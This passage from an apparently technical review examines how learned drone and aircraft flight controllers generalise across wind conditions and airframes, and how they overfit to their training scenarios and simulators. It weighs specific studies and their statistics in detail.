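| Trained in single gusts | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.29–0.30 |
| Trained in random turbulence | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 0.31–0.33 |
| Trained with vortices and fronts | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29–0.30 |
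| Trained in large-eddy simulation | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.29–0.30 |
| PID, transferred gains | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.31 in still air, 0.87 in wind |
| Geometric, tuned on this drone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 in still air, 0.14–0.16 in wind |

The learned policies performed almost equally well in all wind conditions, with position errors of 0.29 to 0.33 metres and crash rates of 0 to 14 percent. On average, they crashed in 3.2 percent of flights in the wind they were trained in and 4.3 percent of flights in other conditions, so training in the test wind brought little advantage.

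The crash figures don't fully support Huang's conclusion that training in single gusts ranked first in every test. Across all five columns, the gust-trained policies crashed 4 times in 250 flights, those trained with vortices and fronts crashed twice, and those trained in large-eddy simulation crashed 5 times. With 50 flights per cell and only five policies per training condition, these results are too close to rank. They suggest that the gust formula, which takes little compute, prepared this drone about as well as the simulated airflow.

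Policies trained in random turbulence did worst, with 22 crashes, slightly more than the 18 for policies trained without wind. This is surprising, since random turbulence is the usual choice in research on learned controllers. One or two poor policies among the five could explain the result.

It is also unclear how far the strongest test winds lay beyond the training range, which the paper's methods section gives as 0 to 8 metres per second and its discussion as 0 to 12. If the methods section is right, the tests at 12 metres per second were outside that range. The learned policies did well in those tests, with no group crashing in more than 12 percent of flights.

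### The two classical controllers

The PID controller's poor record is not strong evidence for learning, because Huang took its gains from a 27-gram Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadrotor, and applied them to an aircraft thirty times heavier. Every PID flight in the plotted comparison ended about 0.2 seconds after take-off, and the same early failure occurred in winds of only 4 metres per second. Huang attributes this failure mainly to the transferred gains.

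The geometric controller is a fairer comparison. It calculates the force needed to correct the drone's position and velocity errors, then rotates the drone so that its thrust points along that force. It has no term for accumulated error. Huang tuned its gains once for this drone in still air and left them unchanged. The controller did not crash at any wind speed, and in one set of flights it held position to about a centimetre, while a gust-trained policy wandered by about ten centimetres. Huang therefore recommends geometric control as the stronger default when a good model of the aircraft is available.

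A controller that hovers within a centimetre cannot build up a 14-centimetre error while hovering, so most of that error must come from the initial climb. The learned policies' scores probably include a similar error from the climb, so the score is only a rough measure of how well each controller resists wind.

### The same test on a 27-gram aircraft

Huang repeated the experiment on a simulated Crazyflie in another 5,040 flights. This drone has a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2.25 and a top speed of 8.3 m/s. An 8 m/s wind accelerates it at about 8 m/s², compared with 0.5 m/s² for the racer. The Crazyflie must lean about 39 degrees to hold position in that wind, and the racer about 3 degrees.

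In random turbulence at that wind speed, crash rates ranged from 36 percent for policies trained in still air to 58 percent for those trained with vortices and fronts. The vortex-trained policies had crashed least on the racer. Still-air training had the lowest crash rate in this test, although Huang says that single-gust training again ranked best. The ranking of training winds evidently either depends on the aircraft or is too noisy to establish with five seeds.

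The ranking of the classical controllers reversed here too. The PID controller, now flying the aircraft its gains were intended for, was more accurate than the geometric controller in light wind. But in wind of 8 metres per second, it crashed in 60 to 90 percent of flights, compared with 0 to 10 percent for the geometric controller. Every controller failed at 12 metres per second, which is faster than the drone's top speed.

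### Why the kind of wind mattered so little

The racer's learned policies never reached the thrust limit, and a 3-degree lean is easy for a drone that can lift four times its weight. Policies trained in still air crashed in 6 percent of flights without wind and in 6 to 10 percent with it, so wind probably had little to do with most of their crashes. The test was therefore too easy to show which training wind best prepares a policy for a harder test.

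The way in which the simulator applies wind also removes some of the differences between the models. It adds a single drag force at the drone's centre of mass:

$$\mathbf{F} = C_D\,(\omega_1 + \omega_2 + \omega_3 + \omega_4)\,R^{\top}(\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{v})$$

$C_D$ is a drag coefficient, $\omega_1$ to $\omega_4$ are the rotor speeds, $\mathbf{v}$ is the drone's velocity, $\mathbf{w}$ is the wind at its centre, and $R^{\top}$ converts the result to the drone's own axes. However realistic the simulated wind is, the formula applies its force at a single point. A vortex that pushes up on one side of the drone and down on the other should roll it, but here it exerts no turning moment. A vertical gust also changes the thrust of real rotors by altering the airflow through them, but the formula covers only drag.

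Olivares and colleagues also let turbulence alter their fixed-wing aircraft's rotation rate relative to the air. This effect matters more for a wide wing than for a 22-centimetre drone in gusts with a length scale of 10 metres. It could still matter for the drone near a building, where eddies are smaller.

Hovering is also a limited task. A drone following a route meets gusts faster when it flies upwind, and it needs some of its thrust for turning. Huang lists route-following and aggressive manoeuvres as the next things to test.

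The large-eddy wind was weaker and more turbulent at the drone's height than at the 10-metre reference height, where the nominal speed of 8 metres per second applies. At 1.2 metres, close to the hover height, the mean speed was only 5.1 metres per second, and the turbulence intensity was about 23 percent, compared with 10 percent at the reference height. The experiment supports the limited conclusion that computationally intensive wind simulation adds little to training for a powerful drone that hovers in wind acting at its centre. It does not show whether the same holds for a loaded drone in the wake of a building.

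### Giving the policy an estimate of the wind

Tasim and Sun simulated a 2.59-kilogram quadrotor in von Kármán turbulence with shear and veer, and gave its control policy an explicit estimate of the mean wind. A neural network produces this estimate from six seconds of sensor readings and control commands, which is possible because the drone's lean depends on the wind. Averaged over a flight, the estimates were typically off by 0.40 metres per second.

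A policy then uses this estimate to correct the output of a classical PD controller, which is a PID controller without the accumulated-error term. If the policy outputs zero, the drone flies as it would under the PD controller alone.

The researchers trained the policy in mean winds of 3 to 12 metres per second. They compared the two controllers in 225 matched pairs of flights, one for each combination of five routes, five wind speeds, three turbulence intensities and three random seeds. Within each pair, both controllers flew in the same wind and with the same sensor noise, so neither had easier weather.

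The policy reduced the average horizontal error from 1.32 to 0.68 metres (48 percent) and was more accurate in every pair. Its advantage grew from 22 percent at 4 metres per second to 62 percent at 12. In another 144 pairs of climbing flights, it reduced horizontal error by 39.5 percent.

Tasim and Sun tested how much the wind estimate contributed by setting it to zero without retraining the policy. The average error rose to 0.985 metres, so the estimate accounted for nearly half of the improvement. However, a zero indicates calm air, so the policy was flying with false information. A policy trained without wind inputs might have learned to detect wind in other ways and lost less accuracy than this one did.

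The 48 percent advantage also depends on the baseline, a PD controller, which leaves a steady downwind error. A classical controller that corrected this error would probably narrow the advantage.

### Beyond the training winds

Tasim and Sun then flew the unchanged policy in nominal mean winds of 13, 14 and 15 metres per second. Across 90 matched pairs, the policy's average error was 1.30 metres, compared with 5.19 metres for the PD controller. The error in the worst flight was 3.8 metres for the policy and 47 metres for the PD controller.

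Those averages imply a 75 percent improvement, which the researchers attribute largely to the baseline's failure. A few flights in which the wind carried the drone far off course raised the PD controller's average well above its median. The PD controller also limits the lean it commands to 35 degrees. The policy adds its corrections after that limit, so it may be able to lean the drone further.

The simulator also capped the horizontal wind at 20 metres per second. Tasim and Sun say this limited the strongest winds in the out-of-range tests and that the 75 percent figure is specific to the capped simulation. The effect could be large, because the nominal speeds apply at a height of 10 metres and shear increases them higher up. In one example flight in the paper, a nominal wind of 6 metres per second became 9.6 at the drone's altitude.

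With the same increase, the top training speed of 12 metres per second would become 19.2, and the test speed of 13 would become 20.8, which the cap would cut to 20. The wind the drone met in this out-of-range test would then be only 4 percent faster than the fastest wind in training. The policy's advantage kept growing between 13 and 15 metres per second, so the cap can't have removed every difference. Still, the result is better evidence of steady behaviour near the edge of the training range than of safety well beyond it.

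### When the wind changes direction

Tests can differ from training in more than wind speed. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow*, trained a simulated glider to fly like an albatross, which gains energy by repeatedly crossing the boundary between slow air near the sea and faster air above. In training, the wind speed above the boundary varied from 6 to 20 metres per second. The best policy reached its target in more than 95 percent of flights.

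The researchers also trained a version that received its measurements in Earth-fixed directions, such as the wind along a fixed map axis. It succeeded in 88 percent of tests with the training wind direction. When the wind came from a different direction, its success rate fell to zero, which more test flights with the original wind direction would not have revealed. A policy that received the same kinds of measurements relative to the glider's heading stayed above 99 percent.

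Chen and colleagues also tested the heading-relative policy in winds that varied from place to place, which were not part of its training. It still succeeded in more than 95 percent of flights unless the wind varied over distances of around 87 metres or less. That is about the shortest distance in which the glider can reverse direction, so the researchers attribute the failures to the glider's physical limits rather than to overfitting. However, the policy received the local wind and its vertical gradient as inputs, which gave it a considerable advantage. The glider was also a simulated point mass, so the study did not test whether a policy can keep a real aircraft stable in such wind.

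### Tests in real moving air

Tests with fans and wind tunnels avoid errors in a simulator's wind model, because real air acts on the whole aircraft. In an important early test, *Neural-Fly* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) flew a quadrotor in a Caltech wind tunnel at wind speeds of up to 12.1 metres per second. Its neural network had learned from 12 minutes of flight data how wind forces vary, and an adaptive controller adjusted the network's output during flight. The result therefore applies to a controller that keeps adapting, not to a fixed policy.

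Caltech's *FALCON* (Lale, Renn and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to steady the forces on a wing in highly turbulent wind tunnel flow, with less than nine minutes of data. The wing was mounted in the tunnel, so the experiment did not test whether a free-flying aircraft could stay on course.

Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation*, flew a real Crazyflie drone weighing about 30 grams in winds that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second. They had trained its policy in a simulator that applied randomly generated forces, which depended on the drone's motion and commands, instead of using any of the wind models described above. In flight, an algorithm continually estimated the actual disturbance and passed the estimate to the policy.

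Zhou and colleagues report an average position error in wind of 8.8 centimetres for the adaptive policy, compared with 9.4 to 11.0 centimetres for four other adaptive controllers. With adaptation switched off, the policy's error was 10.8 centimetres. Adaptation helped far more when the drone carried a swinging payload, cutting the error from 15.2 to 6.7 centimetres. The paper gives no measure of spread for these averages, so it is hard to tell whether the small advantage over the best of the other controllers in wind would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

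Wind speed alone is a poor guide to difficulty, so a test in a wind of 2.5 metres per second is not necessarily easier than a simulated one at 12. By Huang's figures for the two aircraft, a 2.5-metre-per-second wind would accelerate a Crazyflie about five times as strongly as an 8-metre-per-second wind accelerates the racing drone. A report of a wind test therefore needs to give the aircraft's mass, drag and spare thrust along with the wind speed.

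The flights that Zhou and colleagues plot are also short, with an evaluation window of 20 seconds. In Huang's large-eddy wind, gusts near the hover height stay correlated for about 3.6 seconds, so a 20-second flight would encounter only five or six independent gusts.

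## Whether one controller can fly different aircraft

Changing the aircraft can matter more than changing the weather. In Huang's simulations, the racing drone barely had to lean in a wind that made the Crazyflie lean steeply. Developers still want to train one policy and use it on many aircraft, because a new policy for every model, payload or repair takes time to train and needs its own tests.

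### How the aircraft affects the policy

A policy sends commands and receives measurements of the resulting motion. It usually has no direct reading of mass or size, so it cannot distinguish two aircraft that respond in the same way, even if one is ten times as heavy. Many of the properties that matter are therefore ratios.

The thrust-to-weight ratio determines how strongly a command lifts the aircraft. A quadrotor with a ratio of 1.5 hovers at two thirds of its maximum thrust. On a quadrotor with a ratio of 5, the same fraction produces thrust of more than three times the aircraft's weight, so it accelerates upwards at 2.3 g.

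The torque-to-inertia ratio is the turning moment the rotors can produce, divided by the aircraft's resistance to rotation. Eschmann and colleagues used values from 40 to 1,200 for RAPTOR's simulated training aircraft. A quadrotor at the bottom of that range takes about 5.5 times as long to tilt through a given angle as one at the top. Motor delay, the time a rotor takes to reach its commanded speed, adds to the difference. If a policy suited to fast motors controls slow ones, it keeps increasing its correction while the rotors are still changing speed, and the aircraft overshoots.

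The thrust curve, which relates the motor command to the thrust, is rarely a straight line. In RAPTOR's simulator, half the maximum command produces about 31 percent of the maximum thrust.

The centre of gravity determines how the rotors share the load. If the front and rear rotors are 20 centimetres apart and the centre of gravity moves 1 centimetre forward from the middle, the front pair carries 55 percent of the weight. In an aeroplane, moving the centre of gravity backwards weakens the nose's tendency to return to its previous angle and, beyond a certain point, makes the aircraft unstable. Aeroplanes also differ in the aerodynamic coefficients that set their lift and control moments.

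An end-to-end policy has to handle all these differences itself, without a classical rate controller beneath it.

### Four claims

The statement that a controller "flies different aircraft" can mean any of four things:

- It flies the same aircraft with another payload. The mass, inertia and often the centre of gravity change, but the motors and controls do not.
- It flies an aircraft of another size in the same class, such as a larger quadrotor. All the ratios can change, but the four motors still do the same jobs.
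- It flies another class of aircraft, such as an aeroplane. The controls themselves are different.
- It flies damaged or altered hardware, such as an aircraft with a chipped propeller or a jammed rudder. The aircraft may lose its symmetry, and the change can happen in mid-flight.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A new payload is often the mildest change. *Crazyflow* (2026), which presents a drone simulator, tests a policy trained without varying the aircraft's dynamics. The policy flew a different drone, then the original drone with a low battery, with a propeller guard missing and with 11 grams of extra weight, about a quarter of the drone's mass. The extra weight increased the average tracking error, but the policy stayed stable and more accurate than a classical controller, which also got much worse.

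In *MAVEN* (2026), a policy that uses recent flight data to adjust its commands flew a seven-waypoint track three times while the drone's mass varied. The researchers also fitted a propeller that reduced thrust, and moved it to a different rotor for each set of trials. Otherwise, the policy might have passed by learning to compensate for one weak rotor. The drone kept flying fast and safely at every level of thrust loss they tried.

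Another approach is to retrain the policy in flight. Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, continually update a simulator from flight data and retrain the policy in it, which takes about five seconds. In hovering tests with a large disturbance, the original policy settled 1.23 metres from its target and the retrained one 0.105 metres. However, tests before take-off cover only the original policy and the retraining procedure, not the policies it will produce.

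### One fixed policy for two racing drones

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to race both a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadrotor. The 3-inch drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio and less than half the pitch response of the 5-inch one, and its motors spin about 50 percent faster.

The researchers first flew both drones by hand and estimated their parameters from the flight data. They then chose training ranges wide enough to include both. The thrust coefficients correspond to thrust-to-weight ratios of about 5.8 and 11 for the two drones and about 4 to 12 for the training range. The motor time constant varied from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds. Training simulated 100 drones at a time and ran for 100 million time steps.

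The resulting network has three layers of 64 units. It reads the drone's motion, its rotor speeds and the positions of the next two gates, and it outputs four motor commands. It has no memory and no input that describes the drone.

For comparison, Ferede and colleagues trained specialist policies for each drone, varying its measured parameters by 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. Each policy made three real 12-second flights on a figure-eight track. The table gives the gates passed per flight and the average speed.

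| Policy | 3-inch: gates | 3-inch: speed (m/s) | 5-inch: gates | 5-inch: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31 | 6.4 | 46 | 7.8 |
| Specialist, 30% variation | 37 | 6.4 | 41–42 | 7.0 |
| Specialist, 20% variation | 35–36 | 6.5 | 48–49 | 8.1 |
| Specialist, 10% variation | 38–39 | 7.1 | 46–47 | 8.7 |
| Specialist, no variation | 5–7 | 6.5 | 8–13 | 7.3 |

The general policy was about 10 percent slower than the fastest successful specialist on each drone, and on the 3-inch drone it also passed about a fifth fewer gates. The specialists trained without variation failed on the drones they were trained for, so a narrow training range does not guarantee good performance even on one aircraft.

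On the 5-inch drone, the general policy was faster and passed more gates than the specialist trained with 30 percent variation. This is likely because the specialist had to prepare for more lopsided drones, although its training range was narrower in other respects. Its training varied each rotor's effect on roll and pitch independently by up to 30 percent, while the general policy's training changed the four rotors largely together, with smaller differences between them.

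The general policy was slower than the specialists, and it also crashed more often on the 3-inch drone. In 1,000 simulated runs on each drone, it crashed in 5.4 percent of runs on the 3-inch model and 1.2 percent on the 5-inch model. Specialists flying their own drone crashed in at most 0.6 percent of runs on the 3-inch model and 2 percent on the 5-inch model. Three real flights per policy are far too few to detect differences of that size.

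### RAPTOR: inferring the aircraft in flight

To train RAPTOR's policy, which has a memory, Eschmann and colleagues first generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors, with thrust-to-weight ratios from 1.5 to 5 and masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms. Motor time constants ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 seconds for speeding up and 0.03 to 0.3 seconds for slowing down. They calculated each aircraft's arm length and inertia from its other properties, so heavier aircraft usually had longer arms.

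Next, they trained a separate teacher policy for each quadrotor, which took about 34 hours on a laptop. They then trained a single student policy on all 1,000 quadrotors. At each step, they adjusted the student's weights to bring its command closer to that of the quadrotor's own teacher.

The student received no description of the quadrotor. It has a memory of 16 numbers, which start at zero and change with each new observation. To imitate 1,000 different teachers, it had to use those numbers to tell quadrotors apart by how they responded.

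The researchers found evidence that the controller's memory contains information about the aircraft it is flying. A linear formula applied to the memory's 16 numbers predicts the thrust-to-weight ratio with a typical error of about 0.2. They tested the formula on new flights of the 1,000 training quadrotors, so the result does not show how accurate the prediction would be for an unfamiliar one.

The finished policy flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The average tracking error was 11 centimetres on a 10-second figure-eight and 20 centimetres on a 5.5-second version, where the worst result was 29 centimetres.

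Some of the quadrotors bobbed up and down. Eschmann and colleagues suspected that delayed velocity measurements were the cause, and they reproduced the oscillation in simulation by adding a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds. A filter that uses accelerometer readings reduced it substantially. The problem probably came from the electronics around the policy, which a list of masses and motor properties would not cover.

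Several tests went beyond the training range. Training used only rigid frames and identical propellers on each aircraft, but the policy also controlled a quadrotor with a soft frame and one with a mix of two-blade and three-blade propellers. The largest quadrotor could still hover while carrying 1.2 kilograms of water bottles, for a total weight of 2.4 kilograms. The researchers report path-following only with half that payload.

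The test at a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12 used the default quadrotor in the Flightmare simulator. The policy kept the quadrotor stable but had a substantial height error. When the researchers limited the ratio to 5, the top of the training range, tracking became excellent.

The Flightmare quadrotor was out of range but not held out, because it was one of the seven simulated validation aircraft that guided a design choice. Eschmann and colleagues compared networks of different sizes on these seven and cite the comparison to justify a memory of 16 numbers. Five of the seven were also among the twelve test aircraft, of which ten were real and two simulated. Choosing the network size this way probably inflated the results only slightly, since the need to run on tiny processors also favoured a small network.

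### What ten quadrotors represent

The heaviest of the ten real quadrotors weighed about 75 times as much as the lightest, but their thrust-to-weight ratios may have varied much less. Eschmann and colleagues list this ratio for only four of the ten, with values from about 1.75 to 3.9, and put question marks for the other six. They state that nine of the ten were within the training range for this ratio, but the paper does not include enough data to confirm this.

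The ten real aircraft are also a convenience sample. Eight are commercial models costing between $49 and $500, and another research group made the soft-framed one available. Seven of the ten weigh less than 160 grams, while only about a fifth of the simulated training aircraft do. About a quarter of the simulated aircraft were heavier than the heaviest real one, so the real flights did not test the controller at those weights.

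A hundred flights on one Crazyflie would show how consistently the policy handles that aircraft, but not whether it can handle others.

In *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) point out that RAPTOR's method covers only flat, symmetrical quadrotors whose rotors all push straight up. Every simulated thrust curve also had the same shape, which Eschmann and colleagues took from the Crazyflie and scaled up or down, so the real Crazyflie was not entirely new to the policy.

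The outdoor tests, in a wind of about 7 metres per second with gusts up to 10, used only the largest quadrotor. They are weak evidence that the policy could fly a 32-gram drone in the same wind, even though it had flown that drone indoors.

These flights provide no evidence about aeroplanes. RAPTOR has four motor outputs and none for an elevator, ailerons or a rudder. Its inputs don't include airspeed, which determines how strongly those surfaces act. An aeroplane would need a different network and different training.

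### Giving the policy a description of the aircraft

A policy does not have to infer the aircraft's properties if it receives them as inputs. Konstantaropoulos and colleagues used this method for hexarotors, which have six rotors. They describe each aircraft by the accelerations that its rotors can produce. Leaving out gravity and gyroscopic effects, and measuring along the aircraft's own axes, the relation is

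$$\begin{bmatrix} a \\ \dot{\omega} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} B_f \\ mJ^{-1}B_\tau \end{bmatrix} \frac{f}{m}$$

Here $f$ lists the six rotor thrusts, $m$ is the mass and $J$ the inertia. $B_f$ and $B_\tau$ convert the thrusts into total force and torque, $a$ is the linear acceleration and $\dot{\omega}$ the angular acceleration. Each column of the large matrix shows how one rotor pushes and turns the aircraft. The policy has a memory and receives this matrix along with the motor delays and thrust coefficients.

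Training covered masses from 20 grams to 2 kilograms, arms from 10 to 30 centimetres long and rotors tilted by up to 60 degrees. The researchers removed designs that could not hover or turn adequately. They then trained on 2,048 aircraft at a time, returning more often to those the policy flew badly. Training took five minutes on one graphics card. Without further training, the policy flew three real hexarotors, including a random asymmetric design with tilted rotors.

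This range of shapes is wider than RAPTOR's, though it includes fewer real aircraft. The method also requires someone to measure or calculate the aircraft's properties, and a wrong value gives the policy false information. A policy trained for six rotors cannot fly a quadrotor, so the researchers train a separate policy for quadrotors.

Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the information differently. They simulated only one small aeroplane, the CZ-150, despite the title's reference to families of aircraft. Their policy receives six numbers that encode whether the rudder and each aileron have jammed, and at what angle. The study therefore provides evidence about flying with damaged hardware, not about flying another aircraft.

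The simplest method is to add these six numbers to the policy's other inputs. Marquis and Farhood compared it with a hypernetwork, a second network that adjusts the first. In one version, each hidden layer computes

$$h' = \tanh\bigl(s \odot (Wh + b) + t\bigr)$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, and $W$ and $b$ are its ordinary weights. The hypernetwork calculates $s$ and $t$ from the fault description, and $\odot$ means that each number in $s$ multiplies the corresponding number in the layer. A jammed rudder can thus change how the whole policy responds to its other inputs.

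In training, control surfaces jammed at zero, a quarter or half of their maximum deflection in either direction. The tests also included angles between these, and all the policies remained stable at those angles. With a jammed rudder, the average path error was 4.3 metres for the ordinary network and 2.6 metres for the hypernetwork version.

The two networks differed much more when the faulty rudder moved erratically for up to 10 seconds, which never happened in training. The ordinary network had an average error of 30.5 metres and a largest error of 160 metres, compared with 7.7 and 27 metres for the hypernetwork version. The ordinary network had learned to handle a stationary fault, and more tests at intermediate angles would not have exposed its weakness with a moving one.

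The good results also depended on design details. In a second type of hypernetwork, a setting called the rank controls how much the weights can change. Ranks of 32 and 64 gave average peak errors of about 20 metres with the erratic rudder, but a rank of 48 gave more than 150 metres. Marquis and Farhood compared only the best policy of each type. They also assumed that the aircraft could report its faults correctly, and they left real flights for later work.

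### The cost of generality

Eschmann and colleagues compared RAPTOR with a policy they had earlier trained for the Crazyflie alone. On the 5.5-second figure-eight, RAPTOR's error was 19 centimetres and the Crazyflie-only policy's was 17. Their horizontal errors were 19 and 15 centimetres, so RAPTOR's was 27 percent larger. That is a modest loss of accuracy for a policy that can also fly nine other quadrotors, but the comparison covers only the Crazyflie, and RAPTOR's thrust curves came from that same aircraft.

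The performance loss also depends on the task. A racing drone flies near its limits much of the time, where cautious commands slow it down, while a survey drone with plenty of spare thrust may lose almost nothing.

It is unclear whether giving the controller memory or a description of the aircraft reduces the loss in performance. Ferede and colleagues tried giving their racing policy its recent commands, its recent states or the drone's true parameters, and none of these clearly improved its performance. They suggest that longer training, better tuning or another way of representing the parameters might have helped. The representation did matter for Konstantaropoulos and colleagues, whose policy learned much better from the acceleration matrix than from a raw list of physical properties. Their task was to hold a position, though, so the finding may not carry over to racing.

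### Learning to fly a jet from scratch

The reinforcement learning controller that flew on the Citation II jet took a different approach, learning during flight. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) describe its trials, flown from Rotterdam, in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*. The team, from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology, calls the tests the world's first demonstration of an automatic flight control system that learns in flight on a CS-25-class aircraft. CS-25 is the European certification standard for large aeroplanes.

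The controller began each trial without a model of the aircraft. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and estimated how the aircraft responded. It then used the estimates to follow a computer-generated pitch rate or roll rate, controlling only one at a time.

The team flew 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023, at true airspeeds of 91 to 106 metres per second and altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 metres. Assuming standard air density, dynamic pressure varied by about a third from lowest to highest. These conditions cover a small part of a jet's operating range and do not include take-off, landing or flight near the stall.

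Five of the first ten trials failed. In two of the failures, the controller had estimated some of the aircraft's responses with the wrong sign, and in one the team recorded that the controller's commands were also inverted. The team then let the controller keep learning throughout each trial instead of freezing its estimates after an initial phase, and all 11 remaining trials met the team's criteria. Three of these changed the aircraft's configuration: landing gear down, flaps at 15 degrees, and flaps at 40 degrees, where the response oscillated slightly.

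The team reset the controller after every trial, so nothing it had learned carried over to the next one. The flights show that the method can repeatedly learn to fly one jet in several configurations, but not that a policy trained on one aircraft can fly another. Because the method needs no model in advance, it might also work on a different jet, but only flights on that jet would test this.

### Leaving one aircraft out

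Leave-one-aircraft-out testing checks whether a training method works on an unfamiliar aircraft. A developer with ten aircraft trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then starts again from random weights and leaves out a different one. After ten rounds, each aircraft has been left out once. The developer should report all ten results, because a good average can hide one aircraft that always crashes.

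Researchers must also avoid using the held-out aircraft to set the randomisation ranges or choose the network, and must leave its near-duplicates out of training. If a controller is trained on one Crazyflie and tested on another with the same motors and frame, the test covers little more than manufacturing differences.

Ferede and colleagues came closest to such a test when they ran each specialist on the other drone in simulation. The specialists crashed in at least 99.8 percent of these runs, even those trained with 30 percent variation. The general policy succeeded on both drones, but they chose its training ranges to include both. How the general policy would do on a third drone outside those ranges is unknown.

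Leaving one set of parameters out of training is not enough to test whether a policy trained on simulated aircraft can fly a new one, because hundreds of similar sets remain. A stricter test of RAPTOR would leave out a whole range of aircraft, such as every simulated quadrotor above 2 kilograms, and then fly a real one from that range. Repeating RAPTOR's full training ten times would take about 15 days on the laptop that Eschmann and colleagues used. Ten rounds of the five-minute training used by Konstantaropoulos and colleagues would take less than an hour. The number of different real aircraft available is a harder limit on such tests than computing time.

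## How training fits a controller to its scenarios and its simulator

Training overfitting is a policy's reliance on anything that stays the same from one training flight to the next, such as the aircraft, the wind direction or an error in the simulator. If the wind is constant during training, a policy that has memorised it gets at least as much reward as one that reacts to it.

### A lean stored as a constant

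Take a quadrotor of 2.59 kilograms, the mass that Tasim and Sun simulated, and give it a drag area (drag coefficient times frontal area) of 0.038 square metres. In a wind of 8 metres per second at standard sea-level density, the drag is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 C_D A = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.225 \times 8^2 \times 0.038 \approx 1.5\ \text{N}$$

The quadrotor weighs 25.4 newtons, so it has to lean about 3.4 degrees into the wind to stay put.

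Suppose this wind blows from the west in every training flight. The last layer of a neural network usually includes bias terms, which are numbers the network adds to its commands regardless of the sensor readings. When the drone drifts east, the training algorithm can strengthen the policy's response to drift or raise the bias until the drone always leans 3.4 degrees to the west.

The bias earns more reward because it supplies the lean needed to counter the wind without a position error. A policy that has no memory and leans only in response to a position error must stay off target to keep leaning. If it produces 2 m/s² of corrective acceleration for each metre of error, it holds its place against the wind only when it is 29 centimetres downwind of the target. Under the hovering reward given earlier, that offset reduces the 4-point bonus by about 2.5 points per step.

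When the wind reverses, the stored lean pushes the drone in the same direction as the drag. Their combined force of about 3 newtons accelerates the drone at 1.15 m/s² and moves it nearly 60 centimetres in the first second. A trained policy would normally have some feedback as well as the stored lean. With the feedback described above, it would settle on the target in the training wind, 29 centimetres away in still air and 58 centimetres away in the reversed wind.

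### Varied wind and the edge of the range

If the wind blows equally often from the east and the west, a lean stored for one direction is wrong for the other. The constant lean with the smallest average squared error is then zero, so the policy can do better only by working out the lean from its inputs. Its position error and drift show which way the wind is pushing.

But varying one condition in training doesn't stop a policy from fitting another that stays fixed. If the wind speed varies evenly between 0 and 12 metres per second but the wind always comes from the west, the average drag is 1.1 newtons, and the policy still gains by storing a lean for that average. It might then do well in tests at new wind speeds but badly in a wind from the east. Chen and colleagues' glider failed in this way when it received Earth-fixed measurements.

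Randomised training conditions also have limits. Suppose training covers winds of up to 8 metres per second from every direction. If the speeds are evenly spread, only one flight in eight has a wind above 7, and no flight requires a steady lean of more than 3.4 degrees. A wind of 12 metres per second requires 7.5 degrees. The controller may still cope, because feedback produces a larger correction for a larger error. But many networks pass their internal signals through functions that flatten out for large inputs, so the correction may stop growing, and training has had no chance to correct the network's commands in winds that strong.

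Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2021), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Pitch Control under Delay Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well networks handle delays between a command and its effect that differ from those in training. They trained 25 networks to control the pitch of a model aeroplane, five at each of five delays from 0 to 400 milliseconds, then tested all of them in simulation at a range of delays. Networks trained at 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds tended to perform much worse once the delay exceeded the one they had trained with. Those trained at 300 or 400 milliseconds got only slightly worse, but no test used a delay above 400 milliseconds.

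Some networks trained at the same delay tolerated longer delays far better than others, although their learning curves looked much the same. Wada and colleagues concluded that each trained controller needs its own inspection.

### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap puts a number on this kind of failure:

$$G = \bar{J}_{\text{train}} - \bar{J}_{\text{new}}$$

$\bar{J}$ is the policy's average score, such as its success rate, on either the training scenarios or new ones. The gap was 88 percentage points between wind directions for the glider with Earth-fixed measurements, but only about one point in Huang's cross-test of wind models. Any figure for the gap therefore needs a description of how the new scenarios differed from the training ones.

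Early measurements of overfitting came from games. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 100 to 16,000 levels of a platform game and tested them on unseen levels. The gap between training and test performance shrank as the number of training levels grew, but agents overfitted substantially with fewer than about 4,000 levels and still noticeably with 16,000. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chiyuan Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found that agents with perfect training scores could perform very differently from one another in new mazes, much as the networks with similar learning curves differed in their tolerance of delay.

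A policy trained for long enough with domain randomisation has little chance to memorise individual flights. Training on more randomised flights can close the performance gap between training scenarios and new ones drawn from the same ranges, but it doesn't extend those ranges or correct errors in the simulator.

### The simulator as a hidden constant

Every flight in a simulator uses the same equations. If those equations leave out friction or assume too short a delay, the error is present in every training flight, and the controller can fit to it. New random seeds don't remove the error, so a test on held-out seeds can measure the generalisation gap accurately but give no information about the simulation-to-flight gap, the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the real aircraft.

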